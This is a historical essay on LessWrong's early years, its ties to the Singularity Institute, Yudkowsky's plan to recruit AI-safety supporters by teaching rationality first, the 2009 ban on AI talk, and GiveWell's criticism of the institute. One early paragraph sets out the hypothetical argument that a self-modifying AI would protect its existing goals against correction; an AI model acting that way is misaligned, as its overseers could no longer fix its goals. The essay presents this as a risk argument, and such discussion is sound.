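# Rationality and the Singularity Institute's AI agenda on LessWrong, 2009 to 2013

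## LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013

LessWrong is a community blog about human rationality that opened in early 2009. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked for the Singularity Institute, a small American charity that wanted to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. The institute maintained the site in its first years, while also looking for donors and researchers for an AI project that most of the public had never heard of. Readers, critics and the institute's supporters have disagreed about whether the site was mainly for helping people reason better or for finding those donors and researchers.

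### The institute and its view of AI

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). It began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, so older posts use the initials SIAI. It later shortened its name to Singularity Institute, or SI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Singularity" comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who used the word in 1983 for the point when machines smarter than people make the future impossible to foresee.

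The institute's case rested on an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Once machines are better than people at designing machines, they can design successively better designers, and intelligence may far exceed the human level in a short time. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky added an argument about goals. Human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so an AI built without special care would probably not want what people want. He also argued that it would not correct its goals later, because a mind that can rewrite itself will protect the goals it already has, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. Yudkowsky conceded that this argument was informal. The existing mathematics of choice broke down when he applied it to a machine that edits its own decision-making, and he made that breakdown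 his research problem. If all this is right, the builders have to get the goals right before they switch the machine on. The institute used the term *Friendly AI* for an AI more capable than humans that reliably acts for human good. In its view, unfriendly AI was an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

At first the Singularity Institute meant to build a seed AI, a program that improves its own design. A note added to an early strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, describes "a seed AI designed by a private research team". By 2011 the official mission was broader, to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and the institute's work consisted of research papers, LessWrong, and an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, which had about 1,000 attendees. The institute proposed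 to arrange lines of credit because it kept running short of cash for expenses such as payroll. It estimated that another $500,000 in donations would let it hire two more full-time researchers and pay for a few other projects.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Yudkowsky spent years trying to win people over to this case directly. By his own account he got nowhere, and he concluded that his audience lacked the basics needed to follow the argument. He set about explaining those basics on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. The title refers to cognitive biases, the systematic mistakes that human minds tend to make. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces a list of 21 contributors from one of the blog's earliest snapshots. The list includes Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but also academics with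 no connection to the institute, such as the economist Justin Wolfers.

To an ordinary reader, Overcoming Bias could look like an Oxford project. In October 2008, nameandnature (2008) recommended it to friends on a personal blog, calling it the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research centre that Bostrom directed. The title pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) list Hanson as a research associate there. The book collects their debate about the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, so the blog's regular readers had met the AI question before LessWrong existed.

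From August 2007 Yudkowsky posted daily, because he guessed that a daily deadline would make him write faster. On his personal website he puts traffic in this period at around 250,000 pageviews a month. He grouped the posts into themed series, each with a reading order, and the essays of 2006 to 2009 became known as the Sequences. Most of them are about reasoning, with topics such as what counts as evidence, why people defend beliefs they ought to drop, and how words mislead. Some are about AI, and others cover quantum physics, evolution and ethics. In January 2009 he wrote about what a future worth living in would contain, and at the end of the month he began a science-fiction serial about baby-eating aliens. The essays depend heavily on one another, which is one reason regulars kept telling newcomers to read them.

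LessWrong was to be the more open sister site, where readers could publish their own posts. The original plan was for the editors to promote the best of these to Overcoming Bias, but Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky changed this plan around the time of the launch, and the two sites then operated separately.

LessWrong's launch is best dated to late February 2009, when the public could first use the site. Yudkowsky's *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* (2009), published on 26 February (27 February by the archive's timestamp), announced a beta version with no old posts in it yet. Visitors could register and comment, but only administrators could post. On 5 March he announced on Overcoming Bias (2009) that anyone whose comments had earned 20 upvotes could now publish. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to early March, which makes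 sense if a community blog begins when its members can post. Some reference works give 1 February, but that cannot be right, because on 9 February Yudkowsky was still telling readers of Overcoming Bias that the developers had not finished. The LessWrong archive is misleading on this point because it lists dozens of posts from January and early February that he wrote for Overcoming Bias and moved across later.

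| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses incorporate the institute |
| November 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky among the contributors |
| August 2007 | Yudkowsky begins posting daily on rationality |
| 10 December 2008 | Trike Apps, a software company, registers the domain lesswrong.com |
| 26 February 2009 | The beta version opens for registration and comments |
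| 5 March 2009 | Users with 20 points can publish posts |
| End of April 2009 | The temporary ban on discussing the Singularity and general AI expires |
| August 2011 | The institute plans to hand rationality training to a separate organisation |
| May 2012 | The institute announces that organisation's name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) |
| 2013 | The institute renames itself MIRI |

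### What a visitor found

The words "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality" ran across the top of LessWrong's home page. The page's text, *Welcome to Less Wrong*, invited people who wanted to apply the psychology of bias to themselves. It gave three examples: the conjunction fallacy (judging a detailed story more probable than one of the facts in it), the affect heuristic (judging risks and benefits by like or dislike) and scope insensitivity (caring hardly more about a large harm than about a small one).

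Regulars on the site distinguished two meanings of "rationality". Epistemic rationality is forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality is choosing actions that achieve one's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry and correctly puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent, but leaves their umbrella at home, is rational only in the first sense. Neither meaning involves being unemotional or refers to AI.

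*About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which was later updated, explained how the site worked. LessWrong ran on a modified copy of the code behind Reddit, the link-sharing site. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes added up to the writer's score, called karma. A vote on a comment was worth one point and a vote on a main post ten. Publishing on the main blog required 20 points, while posting in a discussion area, added later for rougher material, required two. The site hid comments that fell to minus three unless a reader chose to see them. Editors chose "promoted" posts for the front page based on their substance, clarity, writing, popularity and importance.

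On the same page Yudkowsky listed fifteen sample posts, with titles like "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" and "Politics is the Mind-Killer". Nothing on the page mentions AI. The subject was banned in the site's first weeks, because Yudkowsky had barred discussion of the Singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) until the end of April 2009. Users joked about the ban, and LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records their name for his employer, "The Institute that Must Not be Named". After the ban, AI became one subject among others. The LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ* lists it sixth among twelve topics of interest, between psychology and game theory.

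LessWrong's audience grew quickly. By August 2011 the institute counted more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, and readers were meeting in person in London, New York, Paris and more than twenty other places. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, some of the early users came from SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list, where people had been discussing superintelligent machines since February 2000.

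### Who owned it, paid for it and wrote it

The clearest account of who owned LessWrong came out of a quarrel over a wiki page. In *Who owns LessWrong?*, PhilGoetz (2011) complained that Yudkowsky had reversed his edits to an entry on group selection, a disputed idea in evolutionary biology. He asked who owned the domain, who paid for the servers, and whether the site was still a benevolent dictatorship. Yudkowsky replied that it was. A user called matt, speaking for Trike Apps, said that Trike had registered the domain and paid for and maintained the servers on behalf of Yudkowsky and the institute, and that the moral right to the domain was the institute's. Trike generally did what Yudkowsky told it to do, matt said. If Yudkowsky ever became unbearable, Trike's staff might resign, but they would first hand control back to him and the institute.

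The institute told donors in its 2012 fundraising appeal that it maintained LessWrong with help from Trike Apps, and that salaried staff had written much of the core content. "Help" understates the role of Trike Apps, which was paying for the servers, but the two accounts agree on who controlled the site.

FHI's role is less clear. Yudkowsky wrote on the About page that the site was "brought to you by" FHI, adding that neither FHI nor Oxford University necessarily endorsed what appeared there. He did not mention the Singularity Institute, which had the final say over the site. The temporary ban might explain the omission in March 2009, but the surviving text, which describes features added well after the ban ended, still credits only FHI. By September 2011, LessWrong's *About Less Wrong* described the site as "associated with" both FHI and the Singularity Institute. Nobody in the 2011 ownership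 thread suggested that FHI hosted the site, paid for it or directed it. Its connection seems to have run through Hanson and Bostrom and to have carried over from the older blog.

The appeal's claim about the writing is fair for the Sequences, since Yudkowsky was on the institute's payroll and everyone was supposed to read them. It fits the daily posts less well. The LessWrong Wiki's list for 2009 has roughly 130 posts between 5 March, when posting opened, and the start of April. Yudkowsky wrote about 30 of them. Scott Alexander, who did not work for the institute, wrote another 21 under the pen name Yvain, and Anna Salamon, who did work there, wrote three. Within a month of opening, then, outsiders were producing most of the new material on a site that the institute controlled.

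### What is in dispute

The institute was open about wanting to benefit from LessWrong. In its 2011 plan, it proposed to cultivate LessWrong and the wider rationality community "as a resource for Singularity Institute", and the first item under that heading was to recruit supporters through the site. It wanted more critical thinkers in the world partly "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising". Neither this plan nor the site's About page can be taken as a full account of LessWrong's purpose. The institute was explaining its plans to donors, so it had good reason to present all its work as serving the mission, and the About page was meant for newcomers, so it made sense to focus on what had brought them there. Yudkowsky's posts on the subject are more candid and matter more than either document.

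What LessWrong contained is a separate matter from what its founder wanted. Yudkowsky believed that too much talk of AI would put people off, so a low count of AI posts is compatible with LessWrong being chiefly a recruiting operation or not. It matters more whether general essays on reasoning led readers towards the institute's conclusions. Surveys can show how many readers shared the institute's fears, but they are weaker evidence of the site's influence, because veterans of SL4 held those views before LessWrong opened.

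Donations and hiring are the most concrete evidence of what the site did for the institute, but they don't establish that anyone planned it. Clever, well-paid programmers on the forum would probably have given its host some money anyway. The remaining evidence comes from the period after 2012, when CFAR took over the rationality training and the institute kept the AI research. If the institute had valued the forum only for its recruits, it could be expected to lose interest once it had enough of them.

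## Yudkowsky's case for teaching rationality first and recruiting from the readers

Yudkowsky explained what he wanted from LessWrong in three essays, all from the seven weeks around its opening. He published "The Thing That I Protect" and "...And Say No More Of It" on Overcoming Bias on 7 and 9 February 2009, before anyone could register on the new site. "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes" followed on LessWrong on 29 March. In "...And Say No More Of It", he admitted to "many ulterior motives" for his blogging. One was a plan to "produce rationalists" first and then "try to recruit some of them".

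"The Thing That I Protect" explains what the recruiting was for. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that people become good reasoners by caring about something more than they care about their current habits of thought. Now he told readers what he cared about. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect* passed on the community's summary of his answer, a future "that's a lot better than the present". Yudkowsky said the answer was not Friendly AI ("a thousand times no"), though he thought a carefully designed AI was the safest and shortest way to reach that future. Designing one was an unsolved research problem, and he needed good reasoning to work on it. By his account, then, rationality would have been useful to the institute even if it had never attracted recruits.

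His argument for starting with rationality has five steps, though he never numbered them:

1. Asking people directly to support the AI project does not work.
2. Seeing the case for the project takes better reasoning than most people are used to.
3. A teacher can pass on that kind of reasoning without talking about AI.
4. The teaching succeeds only if the teacher cares about it for its own sake.
5. Some of the people who learn will then join the project, and some is enough.

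### Whether the direct approach had failed

Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent years on "directly launching a Singularity movement" and that "it just wasn't getting traction", but he gave no figures. The best illustration is his March 2009 account, in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, of a fundraising appeal from the institute's early years. He wrote the appeal carefully and sent it to several mailing lists read largely by programmers, atheists, libertarians and science-fiction fans. Almost at once, people began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the institute's mission. Others suggested richer sources of money but didn't offer to contact them.

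Other readers were donating the whole time. One sent $111.11 with a note of solidarity. But no donor posted support to the lists, so each saw only objections and could easily conclude that nobody else had given. Yudkowsky compared this with the annual appeal at his childhood synagogue, where members called out their pledges and people with objections raised them on another day.

The story supports the first step less than it seems to. The appeal did bring in money, but the public reaction was bad. The people on these lists who reacted badly prided themselves on their reasoning, which makes them an odd example of an audience that reasons poorly. Yudkowsky answered that such people were only half trained. They had learned to find flaws in an argument but were embarrassed to agree with one in public, so they could not get anything done as a group. On this view, the institute had to teach readers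 to cooperate as well as to think clearly.

The institute also had some success with the direct approach. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it started the Singularity Summit, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor while Tyler Emerson was executive director, from 2004 to 2009. In a comment on the essay of 9 February, a reader called Hollerith, who thought the Singularity movement had too much traction, asked whether Yudkowsky really thought it had none. Yudkowsky replied that if Hollerith meant the "mutant alternate versions" of the idea that had caught on, everyone could be glad that the public had been slow to accept them. He added that the institute might have to change its name at some point.

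He seems to have used "traction" to mean people who understood his version of the problem, and the complaint is believable in that sense. Around 2013, someone who had read the institute's board minutes gave a similar account of the change in strategy, writing that useful people had come in through the writings on AI, "but not enough of them".

### Whether the AI case takes unusual reasoning

In the common-interest essay Yudkowsky wrote that many causes need "a little more rationality than usual" from their supporters, and even from sympathetic bystanders. His ordinary examples were atheism and the legalisation of marijuana. A campaigner for legalisation would like voters to notice when they back a law for what it signals about them, and to give more weight to inconvenient facts. The institute was an extreme case of the same thing. After years of getting bogged down, Yudkowsky wrote, he "threw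 up [his] hands" and turned to creating rationalists. (The book version of the essay substitutes the institute's later name, MIRI, at this point.)

Yudkowsky wanted rationalists who could "shut up and multiply", his slogan for doing the arithmetic when a lot is at stake and accepting the answer even if it feels wrong. Suppose one project will certainly save 500 lives, and another has a one in a thousand chance of saving a million. The second saves 1,000 lives on average, so someone who multiplies chooses it, though most people would feel better about the first. The case for working on AI risk often has this form, because the work has an uncertain chance of affecting an enormous outcome. For research staff he wanted even rarer people, who were mathematically gifted and had grasped "on a deep gut level" that minds are part of nature and obey ordinary cause and effect.

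Yudkowsky connected bias to AI risk in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". The New Atlantis (2009), an American journal about technology and society, covered the event on its blog. He began with how irrational people are and went through a list of common errors, giving special attention to the conjunction fallacy. The journal's blogger called that example ridiculous, arguing that people who find a detailed story more plausible are not necessarily judging it more probable.

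The conjunction fallacy is an awkward lesson for a recruiter to teach, because the argument about AI is a conjunction. It requires machines to become better than people at designing machines, improve quickly, turn out to have goals that people would hate, and keep those goals. If each step has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 24 per cent. That would still be an appalling risk, and a reader who did the calculation would want to work on it. But a reader who had learned the lesson well could also choose lower probabilities and decide not to.

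Some people left or were never convinced. Robin Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky in their 2008 debate. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* agreed that a rationalist should give to charity where it does the most good, but gave as one reason for leaving that the risk from unfriendly AI seemed too uncertain for anyone to calculate.

These people count against the view that good reasoning is enough to make someone agree with the institute. Yudkowsky needed only the weaker claim that poor reasoning was keeping some potential supporters away. That claim is plausible but hard to test, since an enthusiast can always decide that a particular sceptic has not learned enough yet.

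### Whether anyone can teach it separately

Yudkowsky argued for keeping the lessons apart from the cause. In "The Thing That I Protect", he wrote that if humans ever met aliens, he would expect them to have the same Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, even though they might have worked it out while protecting values that humans would not share. The same goes for people with different causes. He said he had left his own cause out of the earlier essay on having something to protect because mentioning it "would have harmed its integrity".

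Teaching rationality was also easier than promoting the Singularity. Rationality "commands wide respect", he wrote, and movements such as the New Atheism were already moving in that direction. If Friendly AI had not been a problem, he would probably have spent more or less his whole life on human rationality, and he guessed that he would have made much more progress on it by then. This is some evidence that he cared about the subject for its own sake.

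He offered much less evidence that the teaching worked. On the day the common-interest essay appeared, Anna Salamon of the institute asked LessWrong's readers what questions a test of rationality should contain. The site was presented as something that could help people reason better, but its staff were still working out how to measure any improvement.

*Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* contains a reason to doubt the case for teaching rationality first. Yudkowsky recalled an experiment on students with strong political opinions. The students who knew more about the issues were less moved by evidence against their side, because they could raise more objections to it. He thought training in logical fallacies could do similar damage if people learned to spot fallacies only in arguments they already disliked. His remedy was more complete training, in which people would learn to check arguments they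 agreed with just as hard. In early 2009, nobody knew whether a blog could provide such training.

### Serving an open purpose and a hidden one

Yudkowsky wrote on 9 February, "Anything done with an ulterior motive has to be done with a pure heart." In his view, someone who writes about rationality to recruit people still has to write well about it, and too much talk of the cause will spoil the writing. The writer also has to be "willing not to recruit all the rationalists you create".

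A commenter called Nominull thought this was impossible. Nominull argued that you can only maximise one thing and that considering a second goal at all makes you do less well at the first, so nobody can faithfully serve an open purpose while making any move towards a hidden one.

A writer with time for one post this week could explain how to interpret a positive medical test when the disease is rare. A hundred readers would learn something useful, and nobody would think about the institute. Or he could rush through the same mathematics to reach a passage about unfriendly AI. Twenty readers would then learn something, and two would become donors. His hidden motive makes no difference to what he writes if he always chooses the first kind of post, but eighty readers miss out on a lesson each time he chooses the second, so Nominull is right about any single choice like this.

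Yudkowsky replied in a single sentence, telling Nominull to imagine that the people involved "aren't perfect Bayesians", meaning they aren't ideal reasoners, and to ask when "maximizing to first order fails to maximize to second order". He didn't spell out the answer, but the essay suggests one. A writer who picks each post for the recruits it will bring in is maximising to first order. This ignores how the habit affects readers, who notice that the writer is steering them and lose interest.

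In an invented example, our writer has 1,000 readers and plans twenty posts. If he pushes the institute in every post, he recruits 2 in every 1,000 of his remaining readers each time, but a tenth of the audience leaves after each post. He ends up with about 18 recruits and 120 readers. If he teaches first, he keeps all 1,000 readers, and 25 of them join when he finally tells them about the institute openly, about seven more than he would have recruited by pushing it in every post.

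If pushing the institute drives away only 2 per cent of readers each time, it brings in about 33 recruits, more than the honest teacher gets. Yudkowsky's reply therefore depends on how much readers mind being steered, which he did not know. Someone who taught sincerely only because it recruited better would have a reason to stop as soon as the figures changed. But Yudkowsky also wrote that "you do have to care about the rationalist community for its own sake", and a person who does care will go on teaching even when it recruits fewer people.

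Nominull's argument also allows a writer to choose the lesson that helps the institute when two lessons are equally useful to readers. Scope insensitivity, for example, is a respectable finding in psychology that also explains why people are not more worried about extinction. Teaching it early would break none of Yudkowsky's rules. Critics who later accused the site of being a gateway to the AI mission could point to that kind of choice without showing that any post was dishonest.

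### The two-month ban on AI

The first practical result was the moratorium. In his essay of 9 February, Yudkowsky announced that LessWrong would open, at his own request, with a two-month ban on discussing Friendly AI and anything else to do with the Singularity or the intelligence explosion. The site's About page carried a polite request to avoid mentioning the Singularity or artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009, to prevent "topic drift" while the community was getting started. This was a little broader than the ban he had announced, because artificial general intelligence covers any idea about how to build a thinking machine, whether or not it concerns safety.

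One of his reasons was balance, since he had been filling Overcoming Bias with AI for months. He had done so because he was finally getting to say things that had been building up for years, and he apologised to the readers who had no interest in them. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] ...And Say No More Of It*, a later post for people rereading the essays together, mentions only this reason. Yudkowsky also wanted a general audience, and feared that a forum full of AI talk would keep narrowing until it disappeared.

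Yudkowsky gave the most space to how Friendly AI affected people's motivation. He wrote that some subjects make people a bit crazy even when there is truth in them, and his standard example was quantum mechanics. He thought Friendly AI also had a subtler effect, which was to drain people's enthusiasm for everything that had to happen first.

He explained this with an old example about a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen. The lawyer could do more good by working that hour at the law firm and donating the pay, which would hire five people to serve soup. But the hour in the kitchen keeps the lawyer involved and makes a real donation more likely later. AI research had almost no equivalent of the soup kitchen, because outsiders could not do the research. A movement for rationality would have had plenty of jobs for volunteers, such as writing to newspapers, starting a magazine,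 holding events or handing out leaflets on campus.

Yudkowsky had found that people were less keen to hand out leaflets on rationality when they also hoped to help bring about a Friendly AI. In theory they should have been keener, since a leaflet that might serve both aims does more good than one that only spreads rationality. But the leaflets were many steps away from a Friendly AI. They might help raise public interest, which was needed to bring in money to pay theorists, who had to develop the theory before anyone could write the AI and switch it on. People who had that final step in mind found the leaflets dull, while people handing them out for rationality alone had no grander task to compare them with.

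Yudkowsky based this on his experience of running a small movement for more than eight years. That is useful evidence, but the comments under the essay show that AI attracted people too. One reader had arrived two months earlier for the AI posts and begged him to bring them back. Another said he had already done enough to attract supporters, needed only one billionaire, and could stop selling the idea and get on with the work.

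LessWrong users helped enforce the ban by reminding one another of it. In a thread collecting unpopular opinions, a user named Daniel listed several about AI, including that the computer is a terrible metaphor for the brain and that large-scale brain simulation will fail. Another user thanked him but said such topics had to wait until May and that "this thread should go no further". When someone else was surprised that LessWrong had a schedule, another user quoted the wording from the About page. One person asked whether the ban covered Newcomb-like problems, which are puzzles about how to choose when a nearly perfect predictor has already guessed your choice. Regulars usually imagined the predictor as a superior being called Omega.

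In the same thread, users discussed what should happen after April. One suggested a sister site for AI, running on the same software. Salamon liked the idea because LessWrong could then remain a separate rationalist community "even after May". Commenters on the AI site would need to know the material on LessWrong, but LessWrong's users wouldn't need to know about AI. Someone objected that LessWrong's users would still be unable to mention AI when it was highly relevant. Another user proposed labels for contentious subjects, such as Friendly AI and libertarian politics, so that readers could hide the ones they disliked.

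Salamon worked for the institute, yet within LessWrong's first two months she was willing to keep AI off the site for good. This suggests that not everyone at the institute regarded the forum mainly as a place to advertise. But her plan also kept the order that Yudkowsky wanted, in which people would learn to reason on one site and could then move on to AI at the other.

The ban also became a joke. According to LessWrong's wiki, users called the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", after the villain in the Harry Potter books, and gave the institute a matching name. Yudkowsky joined in when he told the story of the fundraising appeal, saying only that it was for a nonprofit "that may not be named". A newcomer who read this in March would have learned that the site's founder had once raised money for a nonprofit, but not which one. The ban kept AI talk off the forum, but while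 it lasted it also made the founder's interest in AI harder to see. An early version of the wiki entry, preserved in LessWrong's revision history, says that the unnamed institute was "presumably" the Singularity Institute, so at least one person documenting the joke seems to have been guessing.

After the ban ended, users published 28 posts between 1 May and the middle of 8 May 2009, on subjects from diet to probability theory, and none of the titles mentions AI or the Singularity. Yudkowsky had done most of the writing about AI on Overcoming Bias, but he wrote only two of these 28 posts, one of which announced that the LessWrong wiki was live.

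### "A cool rationalist project"

Yudkowsky wanted the restraint to continue after April in a milder form. He wrote in February that Friendly AI would be one cause among several on LessWrong, and that supporters of each would come for the company and to improve their skills. They could discuss their cause in posts directly about it but were to leave it out of everything else, and he made no exception for the institute. He called it "dangerously and destructively greedy" to look for ways to steer every related conversation towards your own cause, and expected readers to downvote anyone who did.

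In the common-interest essay, Yudkowsky tries to persuade other causes to accept the same terms. "You can't capture all the value you create," he wrote, but you can capture some of the value that others create. Suppose four causes each teach 100 people to reason better, and each cause later attracts 5 per cent of everyone taught. Each gains 20 supporters, only five of them from its own pupils. The causes could save effort by sharing teaching material. They would have to stop seeing themselves as rivals for a fixed number of rationalists.

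A cause can benefit from such a scheme without helping. If one of the four stops teaching, it still attracts 15 people without the effort, but if all four stop, none of them attracts anyone. Yudkowsky saw that there might be a problem of this kind, and worried in particular about groups that kept their rationalists to themselves and never told them about other projects. He thought this could easily be solved by no longer mentioning such groups in the shared material.

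He also wanted people to advertise their causes more modestly. The incoming president of an organisation he didn't name had once remarked that it had not had much luck with the message "This is the best thing you can do". The X Prize Foundation, which offers large cash prizes for technical feats, had done very well by telling rich people "Here is a cool thing you can do." Yudkowsky thought this made sense because people can't really feel the difference between large stakes and enormous ones, so calling a project the best adds little to their motivation. But it gives the speaker much more to prove, and it invites comparisons that may make donors feel less good about gifts they have already made.

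Yudkowsky thought that arguing about which cause most deserved money could leave all the causes with less. A dollar given to one cause cannot go to another, but he argued that people do not give from a fixed budget. They spread their donations so that they will regret it less if one project fails, and hearing about an extra cause may lead them to give more in total. He saw most potential supporters as people who wish they did more good than they do, and who are limited by willpower before money. He wanted supporters to get used to saying "Here is a cool rationalist project", and anyone who wanted to argue over which cause was best could do so in a special subforum. He thought some projects, such as teaching salsa, would be hard to present as part of the common project of human progress.

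This advice fits badly with the kind of reader he hoped to produce. Someone who has learned to "shut up and multiply" will not be satisfied to hear that a project is cool. They will want to know what it achieves per dollar and whether another project achieves more, and by Yudkowsky's own standards they should. The subforum was for these readers and the gentler approach was for everyone else, so he evidently expected much of the support to come from people who had not fully absorbed the lessons.

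The other causes were mostly not represented on LessWrong. In a later discussion, a reader pointed out that the site had plenty of individuals with other interests but "no causes other than SIAI", even though Yudkowsky had said repeatedly that other causes were welcome. One likely reason is that the institute had the final say over the site. A campaign for legalising drugs would have had to send its supporters to another charity's forum and rely on that charity to decide who had broken the rules about recruiting. Without other organisations, the institute taught readers at its own expense and was the only one recruiting them.

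### How many readers had to join

Yudkowsky wrote that discussing Friendly AI now and then, alongside the other causes, would be enough to recruit "a fraction of the rationalists created", and that discussing it more than that would poison the community. He never estimated how many of the people he taught would work for the institute or give it money.

A tiny fraction of readers could be enough for finding researchers. In 2011, when the institute hoped to hire two more, one suitable person in every ten thousand of the site's 100,000 monthly visitors would have given it ten candidates. Regular donations would need more people, unless the commenter who was counting on a billionaire was right. The last step of the argument could therefore succeed even if the essays changed hardly anyone's mind, so recruits and donations, however many there were, cannot by themselves confirm that people needed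 to learn to reason before they could see the case for AI safety.

Yudkowsky had a different worry about the plan. Just after explaining that rationality was much easier to promote than Friendly AI, he warned that people have to be wary of "substituting easy problems for hard problems", which he called a form of running away. He defended the plan by saying that he had tried the hard way for years and it had not worked. But he did not say how many rationalists would be enough, or when he would return to the AI problem.

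## The complaint that rationality work distracted the institute from AI

Some people judged the institute purely as an AI charity and wanted to know why it spent so much effort on rationality. The best known was Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which researches charities and advises donors on where their money will do the most good. In June 2010 he answered repeated questions from GiveWell's followers about the institute in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that all he knew about the issue came from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from speaking to Michael Vassar, the institute's president. He liked the community because many of its members thought hard about how to do as much good as possible. He also believed that AI carried enormous risks and thought it a shame that so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for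 a donor.

Karnofsky should have been a promising recruit by Yudkowsky's 2009 reasoning. He read the blogs, shared many of the community's values and took the problem seriously. His doubts were about what a donation would achieve. He explained in the comments under his post that he preferred projects with tangible results in the short or medium term, because they can be tested against reality sooner and are more likely to succeed.

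### What the staff were doing in 2011

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and asked him to list everything the institute was doing. The notes, published as Karnofsky (2011), cover the projects of seven people. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic journals. Two others were preparing work for a conference on artificial general intelligence. Murray's fellows were working on how to model friendliness in an AI, but his next programme would be a summer "Rationality Bootcamp".

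The two most prominent people on the list were mostly working on other things. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on practical but confusing subjects such as nutrition. The group was meant to be useful in itself and to demonstrate that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world".

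Karnofsky's opinion of the institute depended heavily on whether its people had rare insight and general rationality. If they did, he thought they should be able to turn those qualities into achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as patents, publications, or commercial products like translation or speech recognition software. The institute's representatives agreed about publications and said they were working on them. They were wary of products, because anything that helped people build general AI might make unsafe general AI arrive sooner.

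Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor, had lower expectations of the research. In the edited transcript of his conversation with Karnofsky that May (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he said he knew little about the institute's research output, and that the institute's most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. On this view, a good deal of writing about AI for the public would count as work on AI.

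### The place of LessWrong in the 2011 plan

The Singularity Institute's strategic plan of August 2011 had three parts: research, gathering people and money, and better management. LessWrong came under the second. Staff were to keep the site active by publishing main posts, and to write material that would make the local meetups more fun and productive. The institute called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent". It also hoped LessWrong would contribute a little to the research through collaborative problem-solving, as the site already had in decision theory.

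Yudkowsky's books had a similar purpose. The institute expected them to attract new readers, who might include "the technical researchers we need". It was therefore keeping its best-known researcher away from research to help recruit others, and he would "return to Friendly AI research" once he had finished the books.

The institute also proposed to hand its rationality training to a new organisation and concentrate on Friendly AI. In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), one reader said this made sense because most people will never do anything connected with AI research, however well they reason. People who gave to the institute expected their money to go to AI research and related work, such as the Singularity Summit. Another commenter worried that if the training succeeded, there might eventually be a self-supporting programme in every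 major city, and running them could take over the institute's attention. Someone replying on the institute's behalf said that people there generally agreed about the split and were still working out how to do it.

At least one donor cared about this kind of clarity. He had given $500 in January and had not intended to give again, especially after reading the "disappointing" interviews with GiveWell. The plan changed his mind, and he gave another $500.

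### Karnofsky's complaint about goals and activities

In May 2012, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained at length why GiveWell still did not recommend the institute. He posted the essay only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. Much of it is a technical argument about AI, and the rest is about whether the institute was an organisation worth supporting.

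Karnofsky described an "overall disconnect" between what the institute wanted and what it did. It wanted to build a Friendly AI, or to develop theory that would help others build one, but it seemed to spend most of its time on other things. It published little for the number of people it employed. Its core staff seemed more focused on LessWrong posts, rationality training and other activities with no clear connection to the goal, and Yudkowsky was writing popular books. Karnofsky thought this work neither advanced the theory nor reached the people most likely to build advanced AI.

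The interview notes from the year before only partly support him. Four of the seven people were writing for academics or preparing for an AI conference. But he was right about Yudkowsky, who by the institute's account had spent far more time than anyone else on the mathematical problems of Friendly AI.

Karnofsky anticipated the reply that improving people's reasoning would, over time, bring the institute more and better supporters. If that was its main activity, he wrote, it became even more important to test whether the institute's own views came from superior reasoning, and he saw no sign of such tests. A church, for example, could run excellent classes in logic and gain members because people grew fond of their teachers and made friends in class. The new members would reason better, but their joining would be poor evidence for the church's doctrines. The institute needed some way to tell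 whether its recruits had joined for better reasons than these.

### Whether the institute's people were unusually rational

Karnofsky had seen many statements by the institute's staff and supporters that implied they were more rational than other people, or understood rationality better. When he asked for evidence, people pointed him to the Sequences. He had read most of them and enjoyed them, and he disagreed with very little, but he would have disagreed with very little before reading them too. He argued that someone can write enjoyable and accurate essays about what makes a good basketball player without being any good at basketball.

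He wanted to see successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He cited Yudkowsky in support of this standard. Yudkowsky had warned readers to be careful about defining the rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility", meaning the person who gets what they want. The institute's people did not stand out by that measure.

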